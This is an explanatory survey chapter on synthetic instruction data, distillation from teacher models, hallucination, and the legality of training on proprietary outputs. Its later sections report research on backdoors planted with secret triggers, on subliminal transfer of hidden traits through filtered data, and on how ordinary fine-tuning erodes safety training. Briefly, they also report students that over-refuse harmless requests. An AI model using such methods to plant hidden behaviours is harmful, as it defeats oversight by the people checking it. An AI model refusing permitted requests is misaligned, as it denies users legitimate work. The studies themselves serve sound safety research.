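A small seed set is one cause of lost variety. Alpaca's prompts, for example, all drew on the same 175 tasks. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect by having a model write short stories from topic lists of different sizes. Shorter lists produced less varied stories, and models trained on those stories did worse on human-written ones.

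Another cause is the generator's tendency to produce probable text, which means that unlikely requests seldom appear, however many times the program runs. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, compared human text with text from Llama 3 8B. (This Luo did not work on WizardCoder or WizardMath.) The model's text was concentrated in the range that is easiest to predict, and more random word choice, at a temperature of 1, did not give it the spread of human writing.

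Rewriting adds a third limit because in-depth evolving is supposed to keep the original subject. WizardLM therefore also has an in-breadth prompt. Tree-Instruct states explicitly that rewrites closer to the original are better for studying complexity but do less to widen the dataset.

### When more diversity does not help

Zhu and colleagues trained models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on generated data at seven levels of diversity. They measured diversity as the share of five-word sequences that were different:

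$$\text{distinct-}5 = \frac{\text{number of different five-word sequences}}{\text{total number of five-word sequences}}$$

In the main experiment, more diverse data generally gave a lower loss on human-written test data. But training on human data always gave the lowest loss, even for the story task, where the generated stories were more varied than the human ones.

This probably happened because the generated stories differed from human stories in other ways, including length. As they became more diverse, their measured distance from the human data grew from 2.5 to 3.0. For the other task, answering questions about long texts, the distance was only about 0.01. Variety helps if it covers what users will ask, but the story generator was adding variety outside that range. The test may exaggerate the harm, because learning a different style can by itself raise a model's loss on human stories.

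Model size mattered too. On the question-answering task, the smallest model got worse as the data became more diverse, perhaps because it already struggled with long texts. In another test with datasets of different sizes, the 1-billion-parameter model improved at first and then declined.

### Where output diversity falls

A narrow dataset can also make the student's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this through the training of Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers released a copy after every stage. For each prompt across 15 tasks, they generated 16 answers and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

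The model has several versions. *Think* was trained on 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning from the teacher models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. *Instruct* was trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. *RL-Zero* went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

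| Version | Change at instruction tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. Think lost most of its diversity while imitating two teachers, and Instruct lost more of its diversity later. Karouzos and colleagues recommend using more than two teachers when varied output matters. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct started from the tuned Think model and recovered some of the diversity that Think had lost. Both versions finished with about a third of the base model's diversity, so the broader data made little difference in the end.

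Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. On HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On IFEval, 83% remained. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points, compared with 24 points for the base model. The similarity of Think's answers limited its gain, but Think also had much less room to improve, because it was right 93% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

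### Repeated rounds and model collapse

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety or accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-written data. A simple calculation shows how rare material can disappear. If a kind of task makes up a share *p* of a model's output, the chance that a sample of *n* tasks contains none of it is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing a task that appears one time in a thousand. A model trained only on that sample may produce such tasks even less often, which would make the next sample more likely to miss them.

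Whether this happens in practice depends on what each generation trains on. Zhu and colleagues trace the original finding to Shumailov and colleagues, who replaced the human data with the previous model's output at every step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead added the generated data to the human data, and the error stayed within bounds. Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1% of generated data can cause collapse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an error that stays within bounds can still be higher than it would be with human data alone.

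Luo and colleagues tested the second situation with instruction tuning. Over five rounds, each of five small chat models generated new instructions, which joined the human data, and the team retrained the original model on everything so far. These are the averages over the five models and four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, calculated from the published results:

| Training data | Average score |
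|---|---|
| None (the original chat models) | 55.5 |
| Human data only | 56.6 |
| Human data plus five rounds of Self-Instruct | 55.9 |
| Human data plus five rounds of KITE | 57.4 |

Adding Self-Instruct data to the human data gave worse results than using the human data alone, though it did not cause a collapse. When Luo and colleagues looked more closely at Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, they found that training on generated data had improved some skills that were already strong and weakened others, such as algebra.

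KITE, their own method, works against this by finding the model's weak skills and generating instructions for them. It also makes unlikely words more likely. If a word has probability *q* and is the *r*th most likely choice, its new probability is proportional to

$$q \times r^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an 8 to 1 preference for the most likely word over the second most likely becomes 4 to 1. KITE then selects instructions on which the model's sampled answers disagree moderately, because these are neither too easy nor too hard.

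One of the five models, Llama 3.2 3B, kept improving for nine rounds, by smaller amounts each time. This shows that repeated rounds don't have to end in collapse, at least when the human data is kept. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, checked the answers for every method, so the result doesn't establish that a model can improve entirely by itself.

### Alternatives to a small seed set

Magpie needs no seed tasks. Xu, Jiang and colleagues, who also compared the 19 teachers, give a chat model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model generates a plausible request and then answers it. The main cost is running the model, and the method requires control over the exact text the model receives. The requests still come from one model's predictions of what users ask, so they reflect that model's tendencies.

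In instruction backtranslation, a model reads a human-written web passage and writes an instruction that the passage would answer well. This gives the student varied human-written answers, but the method needs some existing instruction-answer pairs to train the model that writes the instructions, and a filter to remove passages that make poor answers.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, replaced the seed set with real users' requests. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing datasets, and turned them into about 18 million templates, such as "Compare and contrast *entity A* and *entity B*". The pipeline then works as follows:

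1. An embedding model finds up to six templates that suit a web document, including ones for different parts of a long text.
2. A 3B model fills in each template from the document and writes an answer, at least 80% of which must be text copied from the document.
3. A judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those with 4 or more.

This produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one large web collection, using 4.3 million of the templates. No template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. But about half came from templates based on a single dataset of search questions, GooAQ, so a large number of templates does not guarantee an even spread of tasks.

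Patel and colleagues used the data to train 1.8B models from scratch instead of tuning an existing base model. On MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks, the FineInstructions model scored 33.0. A model trained in the ordinary way on the same documents, with the same number of tokens, scored 24.0. That model had not been trained to answer questions, so the fairer comparison is with the 27.1 scored by an earlier method that also turned the documents into questions and answers.

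The pipeline takes far more work than writing 175 seed tasks. A 70B model first had to label tens of thousands of examples for each stage, so that the team could train small models to process about 300 billion tokens. To save computation, the 3B model writes only the beginning and end of a copied passage, and a program fills in the rest. The pipeline also handles complex templates poorly, because few documents contain everything needed to fill them in.

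## What a student gains from its teacher's outputs

A student's scores can rise because it has gained knowledge or a skill, or only because its answers now look like its teacher's. Alpaca beat text-davinci-003 by 90 wins to 89 in its developers' own comparison, but it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how much of such a result comes from imitating the teacher's style in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

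"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes training GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. People had already posted most of this text online, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public dataset that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

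About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure includes ties, so it is not a win rate. The team had also left out programming prompts, which crowdworkers could not judge reliably, so the ratings don't cover one of the areas where a small model is weakest.

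Training on more of the teacher's outputs brought little improvement on the MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions benchmarks, and some scores fell below those of the untuned model. Crowdworkers' ratings also levelled off quickly as the amount of data grew. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

### Similar style, different facts

Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely LLaMA's answers resembled ChatGPT's after different amounts of training. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit on the resemblance.

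| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

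The student had fully acquired an authoritative tone after training on 20 million tokens, and by 150 million it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. One prompt was about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. Both models wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was completely wrong. A crowdworker with no background in the subject would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

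### Closing the gap on Natural Questions

The team also tried a narrower kind of imitation. It took ten questions with answers from the Natural Questions validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time, and had it write similar ones. This produced 6,000 short factual questions with answers. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Student | Untuned | After broad data | After targeted data | ChatGPT |
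|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The share of the gap between student and teacher that training closes is

$$g = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{\text{teacher's score} - \text{score before}}$$

For the 13B model, the targeted data closed 64% of the gap, or (27 − 20)/(31 − 20), and the broad data widened it by 45%, or (20 − 15)/(31 − 20). For the 7B model, the targeted data closed 36% of the gap and the broad data widened it by 50%.

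Most of the 64% probably reflects facts that LLaMA had already stored and now gave in the right form, because the 6,000 answers in the targeted data can cover only a tiny part of the facts tested. LLaMA's developers had reported that the untuned models score 22.0 and 28.1 on Natural Questions when the prompt contains five worked examples. Training on the targeted data thus achieved about as much as adding those examples to the prompt.

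Part of the broad data's harm may also come from the form of the student's answers. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a student that puts the correct name inside a conversational sentence can be marked wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

The study's finding that broad imitation improved no benchmark also depends on the data it used. On HumanEval, WizardLM 13B scored higher than untuned LLaMA, but Vicuna scored lower. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations, which also made up most of the conversations in the study.

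### Why copying may teach guessing

Like the Self-Instruct team, Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning as a light adjustment that draws out knowledge from pretraining and adds little new knowledge. They also warn that imitating a better-informed model could do harm, an argument they take partly from OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman predicted that small models trained with Alpaca's recipe would hallucinate more, because training a model on facts it doesn't have teaches it to make up answers. Suppose the training data contain the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" and the answer "Solo". If the model already has this fact from pretraining, it learns to answer questions with facts it has stored. If it doesn't, it learns to produce an answer anyway, even though the training example is true.

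The same idea appears in Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), with a short formula. Let *h* be a piece of information that the teacher has and the student lacks. The student's best imitation of the teacher's answer *x* is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(h) \, P(x \mid h)$$

This is the same as drawing *h* at random according to the probabilities the student assigns, then writing as if *h* were certain. Suppose a student gives the title "Solo" a probability of 30% and splits the other 70% between two wrong titles. Its teacher always states the title without hedging. The best imitation does the same, and is wrong 70% of the time. The student would have a higher training loss if it wrote "I'm not sure", because the teacher never wrote that in this context.

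Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied the argument to models trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models and also described the opposite error. When the teacher declines to answer because it lacks a fact, the student learns to decline even if it has the fact. Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy, since the model then writes its own answers and loses reward for invented ones.

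Readers of the post raised two good objections. Training on "Solo" also makes the model more likely to produce "Solo" next time, so it may simply learn the fact. And in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models tuned on human demonstrations made things up less often than untuned GPT-3, which the argument doesn't predict.

### Tests of the guessing argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model factual questions, such as where a place is, 170 times each, varying the prompt and using random sampling. They labelled a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then trained the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

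The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the facts are unknown, accuracy is about 40.6 when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. It falls to 36.4 once the model has learned the unknown facts too.

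The harm came late in training. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference when training stopped at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, but it made a large difference after 50 passes. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on questions the base model had always got right fell from 95.6% at the earlier point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Alpaca and WizardLM were each trained for three passes, so they may have avoided most of this effect, although passes through such different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

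#### Guessing or forgetting

A drop in accuracy on questions that the model used to answer correctly looks more like forgetting than guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports this explanation with invented place names. After a model learned that a city called "Bergadena" is in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece did not cause such mistakes, even when the model learned many other new facts too. The model knew neither name beforehand, so if the cause were training it to answer without knowledge, both names should have led to mistakes. The paper attributes the mistakes to interference between facts that the model stores in similar ways. Training that also keeps the model's outputs close to its earlier ones reduces the problem.

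Guessing also seems to occur. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took a set of ordinary instructions and answers written by volunteers, split each answer into separate claims, and tested whether the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall each claim when questioned in several ways. They then built three versions of the training data that differed in the share of factual claims the base model could recall. All three used the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals each.

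The team tested the three students by requesting biographies of 500 people. A program checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Share of recalled claims in the training answers | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Supported share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three students saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the first refused often when tested. The other two had also trained on answers that went beyond what the base model could recall, and they wrote a biography of almost anyone. This is what we would expect if Schulman's argument is right. However, the training answers differed somewhat in length, and the team tested only one base model.

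A more cautious student leaves out supported claims as well as unsupported ones. Becker and colleagues also compared ordinary training with their full method, which rewrites the answers to remove claims the model can't recall. Based on their published counts, the full method reduced unsupported claims in the biographies by about 78%, but it reduced supported claims by 49%. The student refused 252 of the 500 requests, compared with 4 after ordinary training.

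In distillation, the most informative answer is not always the best one to train on, because the extra facts in a stronger teacher's answer are the ones a small student is least likely to have stored.

### Explanations and reasoning traces

A teacher's text can contain explanations as well as facts. Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, was an early challenge to the view that imitation teaches only style. Microsoft had ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain their answers step by step, and trained LLaMA 13B on about six million of these explanations. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca matched ChatGPT and scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, but it still trailed GPT-4.

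Stronger evidence came from reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its large reasoning model and used them to tune smaller Qwen and Llama models. These students had no reinforcement learning of their own. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on a single attempt. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

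| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

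A program scores each answer by comparing it with a reference or running the code, so style can't explain these scores. The two 32B rows are the most useful comparison. The student that imitated DeepSeek-R1 solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the same kind of base model solved 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME math problems as GPT-4o, but it scored 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which requires more knowledge of science, and only half as high on programming.

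#### More data and better data

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, repeated this approach with public data. Their project released four generations of 7B students:

| Training examples | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| 1 million | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| 1.2 million | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

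Scores here rose with every generation of the dataset, whereas more imitation data had not improved benchmark scores in the 2023 study. The last generation had just 20% more examples than the one before but raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 15 points, so the amount of data was not the only cause. By then the team had run more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and answers. It had also switched to a teacher that produced better students than DeepSeek-R1 did, even though the new teacher scored lower than DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks.

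Two of its findings contradict common advice. Questions from one or two good sources worked better than a mixture of 8 or 16, and none of the methods for filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement. The second result may not hold outside reasoning tasks, because a long solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many useful steps, unlike a one-line answer with a false fact.

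Guha and colleagues report that their final model beat DeepSeek's 7B student by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. Most of that lead depends on how each team ran the test. Guha's team measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2, whereas DeepSeek reports 49.1. Using DeepSeek's figure would cut the lead to less than 5 points.

### Skills and facts in a controlled test

Competition mathematics needs both stored facts and the skill of combining them, so these scores can't show which of the two a student gained. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, separated them with an artificial task. A "fact" was a table that assigns a random digit to every pair of digits, which a model can only memorize. The "skill" was working through a branching calculation, holding one result while computing another.

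The student started with 20 tables and could handle calculations without branches. One teacher had five more tables, and another could handle branches. The team used *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes an attempt and then learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next token of it. Averaged over four base models, the results were:

- **Skill:** students solved 79.1% of calculations with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% when the teacher lacked the skill.
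- **Facts:** students answered 13.1% of single questions about the five new tables.

The student had almost never solved such a problem before, so its gain in skill went beyond making better use of what it could already do.

The weak transfer of facts turned out to depend on the loss. For a possible next token *v*, let $P_T(v)$ be the teacher's probability and $P_S(v)$ the student's. The usual loss in on-policy distillation, *reverse KL divergence*, is

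$$D = \sum_v P_S(v) \log \frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}$$

*Forward KL divergence* swaps the two models. The strength with which one training step pushes token *v* upwards is then

$$\text{forward: } P_T(v) - P_S(v), \qquad \text{reverse: } P_S(v)\left[\log \frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)} + D\right]$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and each spreads the rest evenly over the nine other digits. The push from forward KL is 0.989, and the push from reverse KL is about 0.011, or 86 times weaker. Reverse KL multiplies its push by the student's probability, so it hardly promotes an answer the student would almost never give.

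With forward KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11% to 54% for Qwen3 4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma 2 2B. Accuracy was almost the same whether the training text came from the student or the teacher. The ordinary loss on a teacher's text, which Alpaca and WizardLM use, approximates forward KL, so distillation on text can add facts to a student. But the five tables had only 500 entries in total, and the training data repeated them, whereas Alpaca's data mention most facts once.

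Tang and Yang also tried on-policy distillation with reverse KL on real questions. On questions about events of 2026, a student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6% after distillation, although its teacher scored 84.6%. On competition mathematics, distillation from a different teacher raised the score from 17.4% to 23.9%. That gain is only 13 problems out of 201, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Whether the later results refute the 2023 study

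Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly through imitation would take a far larger, more varied and better dataset, or a more capable base model. They found that imitating a single skill was much more feasible, and noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

The reasoning students of 2025 met most of these conditions. Their base models were much stronger than LLaMA, and DeepSeek's 7B student started from a Qwen model already specialized in mathematics. Their data concentrated on mathematics, code and science, and there was far more of it. Even at an average of 1,000 tokens each, which is low for reasoning traces, DeepSeek's 800,000 samples would contain over five times as many tokens as the largest dataset in the 2023 study.

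So the later results don't overturn the 2023 measurements, but they do count against the accompanying advice to build better base models "rather than taking the shortcut of imitating proprietary systems". For a fixed 32B base model, imitation produced better reasoning than DeepSeek's own large-scale reinforcement learning, though it required a teacher that had already been trained by reinforcement learning.

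Later work supports the warning about evaluation. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticizes the assumption that a student which matches its teacher on the main benchmark has kept the capability behind the score. For example, judging the 1.5B student in DeepSeek's table by its mathematics scores alone would give a very misleading picture of what it can do.

### Refusals and safety training

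A student can also pick up its teacher's safety behavior. In the 2023 study, students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's output. The study tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that tend to lead language models to produce offensive text. The students learned to decline these prompts as ChatGPT does, so they got some benefit from OpenAI's safety training without going through it themselves.

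What a student inherits from its teacher depends on what the training text contains. Alpaca's training data seldom includes a refusal, and the model produced toxic text. DeepSeek gave its large reasoning model a round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found no documented safety training for the students trained on that model's outputs. Those students could inherit only what was in their 800,000 training samples, which were mostly about reasoning.

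A student that imitates a teacher's text does not gain protections that are separate from the teacher model, such as a risk control system that runs alongside it. When DeepSeek tested its own model with prompts designed to get around its safety training, the model gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with a separate risk control system.

Instruction data can also weaken a model's existing safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tuned the chat version of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmless datasets, including Alpaca's, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. This is probably because nearly every record answers the request, so training makes the model more likely to answer any request. Alpaca and WizardLM started from a base model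 and had no safety training to lose, so the risk is greater for someone who tunes a finished chat model on the same data.

A small addition to the training data can undo much of the damage. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added a few hundred examples of safe responses to Alpaca's data and trained LLaMA on the result. The model became much safer with little loss of ability, but with too many such examples, it began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

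Some changes are harder to notice than refusals, which are easy to count. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that distillation can alter a model's fairness and social biases without this showing in the usual performance scores.

### Traits in unrelated data

Filtering a teacher's text for unwanted content can fail to keep the teacher's traits out of the student. In a 2025 study, published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect persisted when the data was filtered, but it required the teacher and student to share a base model.

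A short calculation shows why a shared base model matters. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change $\delta$ to its parameters, and the student is the base model itself. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\delta$, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. One step of training on the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

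$$\Delta = \eta \, J^{\top} J \, \delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

$$\delta^{\top} \Delta = \eta \, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, whatever the input was about. Imitating the teacher on number sequences therefore moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them. The teacher's preference for owls is part of $\delta$. If the student has a different base model, the same change to its parameters doesn't correspond to a preference for owls. The calculation covers one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be.

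Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two hidden properties in teachers. They trained some teachers on benchmark questions and others to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger (a backdoor). Students then learned either from number sequences or from the teachers' answers to ordinary instructions.

In some cases, students improved on benchmarks after training on a teacher's number sequences. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Qwen3 0.6B scored 56.3% after training on sequences from a benchmark-trained teacher and 47.4% after training on sequences from an ordinary one, a difference of about 100 questions. On GPQA Diamond, the difference was only three questions, and the Gemma students gained nothing on ARC-Challenge from number sequences. The Qwen teacher had 1.7 billion parameters, so it and the student had different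 base models from the same family. The requirement that teacher and student share a base model may be looser than the first results suggested, at least for this kind of property.

The backdoor hardly transferred through text. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests with the trigger, while students trained on their text refused at most 3% of these requests. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5%. Mansurov and colleagues explain that benchmark training changes a teacher's choice of words almost everywhere, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present.

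Alpaca and WizardLM are unlikely to have picked up hidden traits through subliminal learning, because LLaMA and OpenAI's models do not share a base model. Subliminal learning is a greater concern when a company trains a new model on the outputs of an earlier version built on the same base. Self-Instruct also involved a shared base, since it trained GPT-3 on its own outputs.

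## Whether training on proprietary outputs is permitted

Taori and colleagues barred commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons: LLaMA's noncommercial licence, the lack of adequate safety measures and OpenAI's ban on using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A developer could avoid LLaMA's licence by choosing another base model, and could add safety training. OpenAI's ban was harder to avoid because it applied to the text used to train Alpaca. The same problem applied to WizardLM and Vicuna, because ChatGPT had written the answers in their training data.

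The Stanford team treated OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to develop competing models as an obstacle to commercial use but not to research. This reading is plausible because a university's research model doesn't obviously compete with a company's product. But the team also published its data under a Creative Commons licence for noncommercial use, so other developers could train on OpenAI's text without dealing with OpenAI.

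### What the terms prohibit

In its *Education terms*, OpenAI still forbids customers to "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and its *Business terms* contain a similar clause. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists the same restriction for European users.

Most other providers have something similar. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a study by a computer scientist and a law professor, collected these examples:

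| Provider and date of terms | What users may not do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Develop products or services "that compete with our Services", including by training AI models |
| Google, for the Gemini API, February 2025 | "develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Microsoft, for Copilot, July 2024 | "create, train or improve (directly or indirectly) any other AI service" |
| Meta, for Llama 2, July 2023 | Use the model's output to improve any other large language model |

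Microsoft's clause applies even to new services that don't compete with Microsoft's. A year earlier, Microsoft researchers had helped build WizardLM from ChatGPT's answers. A ban limited to competing models may not be much narrower, because a general-purpose chatbot competes with almost any other language product.

Meta lifted its restriction with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers may now train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

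### Who owns the outputs

The same terms generally leave any rights in the outputs to the user. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, users keep their rights in what they type. The December 2024 terms that Henderson and Lemley quote also give users OpenAI's rights in the output, "if any". Google doesn't claim ownership of what Gemini generates. Like OpenAI, Anthropic transfers its rights in the output, but only to users who comply with its terms, so a user who trains a competing model might not receive them.

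A customer can therefore own an answer and still have promised not to train a competing model on it, since people can agree to limit what they do with their own property. But the provider then has to rely on that promise, because it cannot claim that the customer took its property.

### Whether copyright covers them

The words "if any" matter because there may be no rights to transfer. US copyright requires a human author. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If someone asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes, structure and words. The Office concluded that such a poem has no human author and therefore no copyright.

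By this reasoning, text-davinci-003's answers in the Alpaca data are probably free of copyright. The people who wrote the 175 seed tasks may have rights in those tasks. Copyright can also cover a creative selection of unprotected material, but Alpaca's program selected records by fixed rules such as word overlap. If nobody holds a copyright in the records, the noncommercial licence on them is weak, because such a licence works by permitting uses that copyright would otherwise forbid.

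Training on material written by people raises separate copyright questions. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research platform on material from Westlaw, a competing service (MediaPost's *Thomson Reuters Prevails In Copyright Battle With AI Company* (2025)). The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled against the company in 2026, after it had closed. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright lawyers expected others to test the ruling's reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

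The Ross case gives OpenAI or Anthropic little direct help against a company that trains on their models' outputs, because it depended on a copyright in the training material. It threatens the AI companies more, since they have trained on large amounts of human writing.

### Whether a provider can enforce the ban

Without copyright, a provider's main legal claim is breach of contract, and it first has to show that a contract existed. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but not terms that merely appear somewhere on a website. They sometimes enforce terms when a sign-in page says that using the service means accepting them. Henderson and Lemley found this kind of notice for ChatGPT, and found that opening a new Claude account required accepting the terms. Someone who opens an account to collect training data has therefore probably made a contract.

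The harder question is whether federal copyright law overrides that contract. US courts enforce contracts under state law, and federal law blocks state claims that are equivalent to copyright or conflict with its purpose. Lawyers call this *preemption*. The courts disagree about how it applies to contracts:

- **ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996).** The Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that copyright applies to everyone, whereas a contract binds only the people who made it, so the two are not equivalent. Many courts follow this decision.
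- **ML Genius v. Google (2022).** Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit blocked the claim because it was an attempt to control copying, which is the subject of copyright law.
- **X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024).** The social media company X sued a firm that collected and sold public posts. A California district court blocked the claims because X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts that belonged to its users.

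The decision about X is the most relevant to bans on distillation. The judge objected that X's terms would give it a power to exclude others that its users had never granted. The terms would also override *fair use*, the right to use copyrighted work in certain ways without permission, and restrict material that copyright law deliberately leaves free. Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training competing models raise all these problems and are the least likely of the AI companies' terms to survive in court. They think bans on harmful uses, such as impersonating someone, have a better chance because those bans protect interests other than control over copying.

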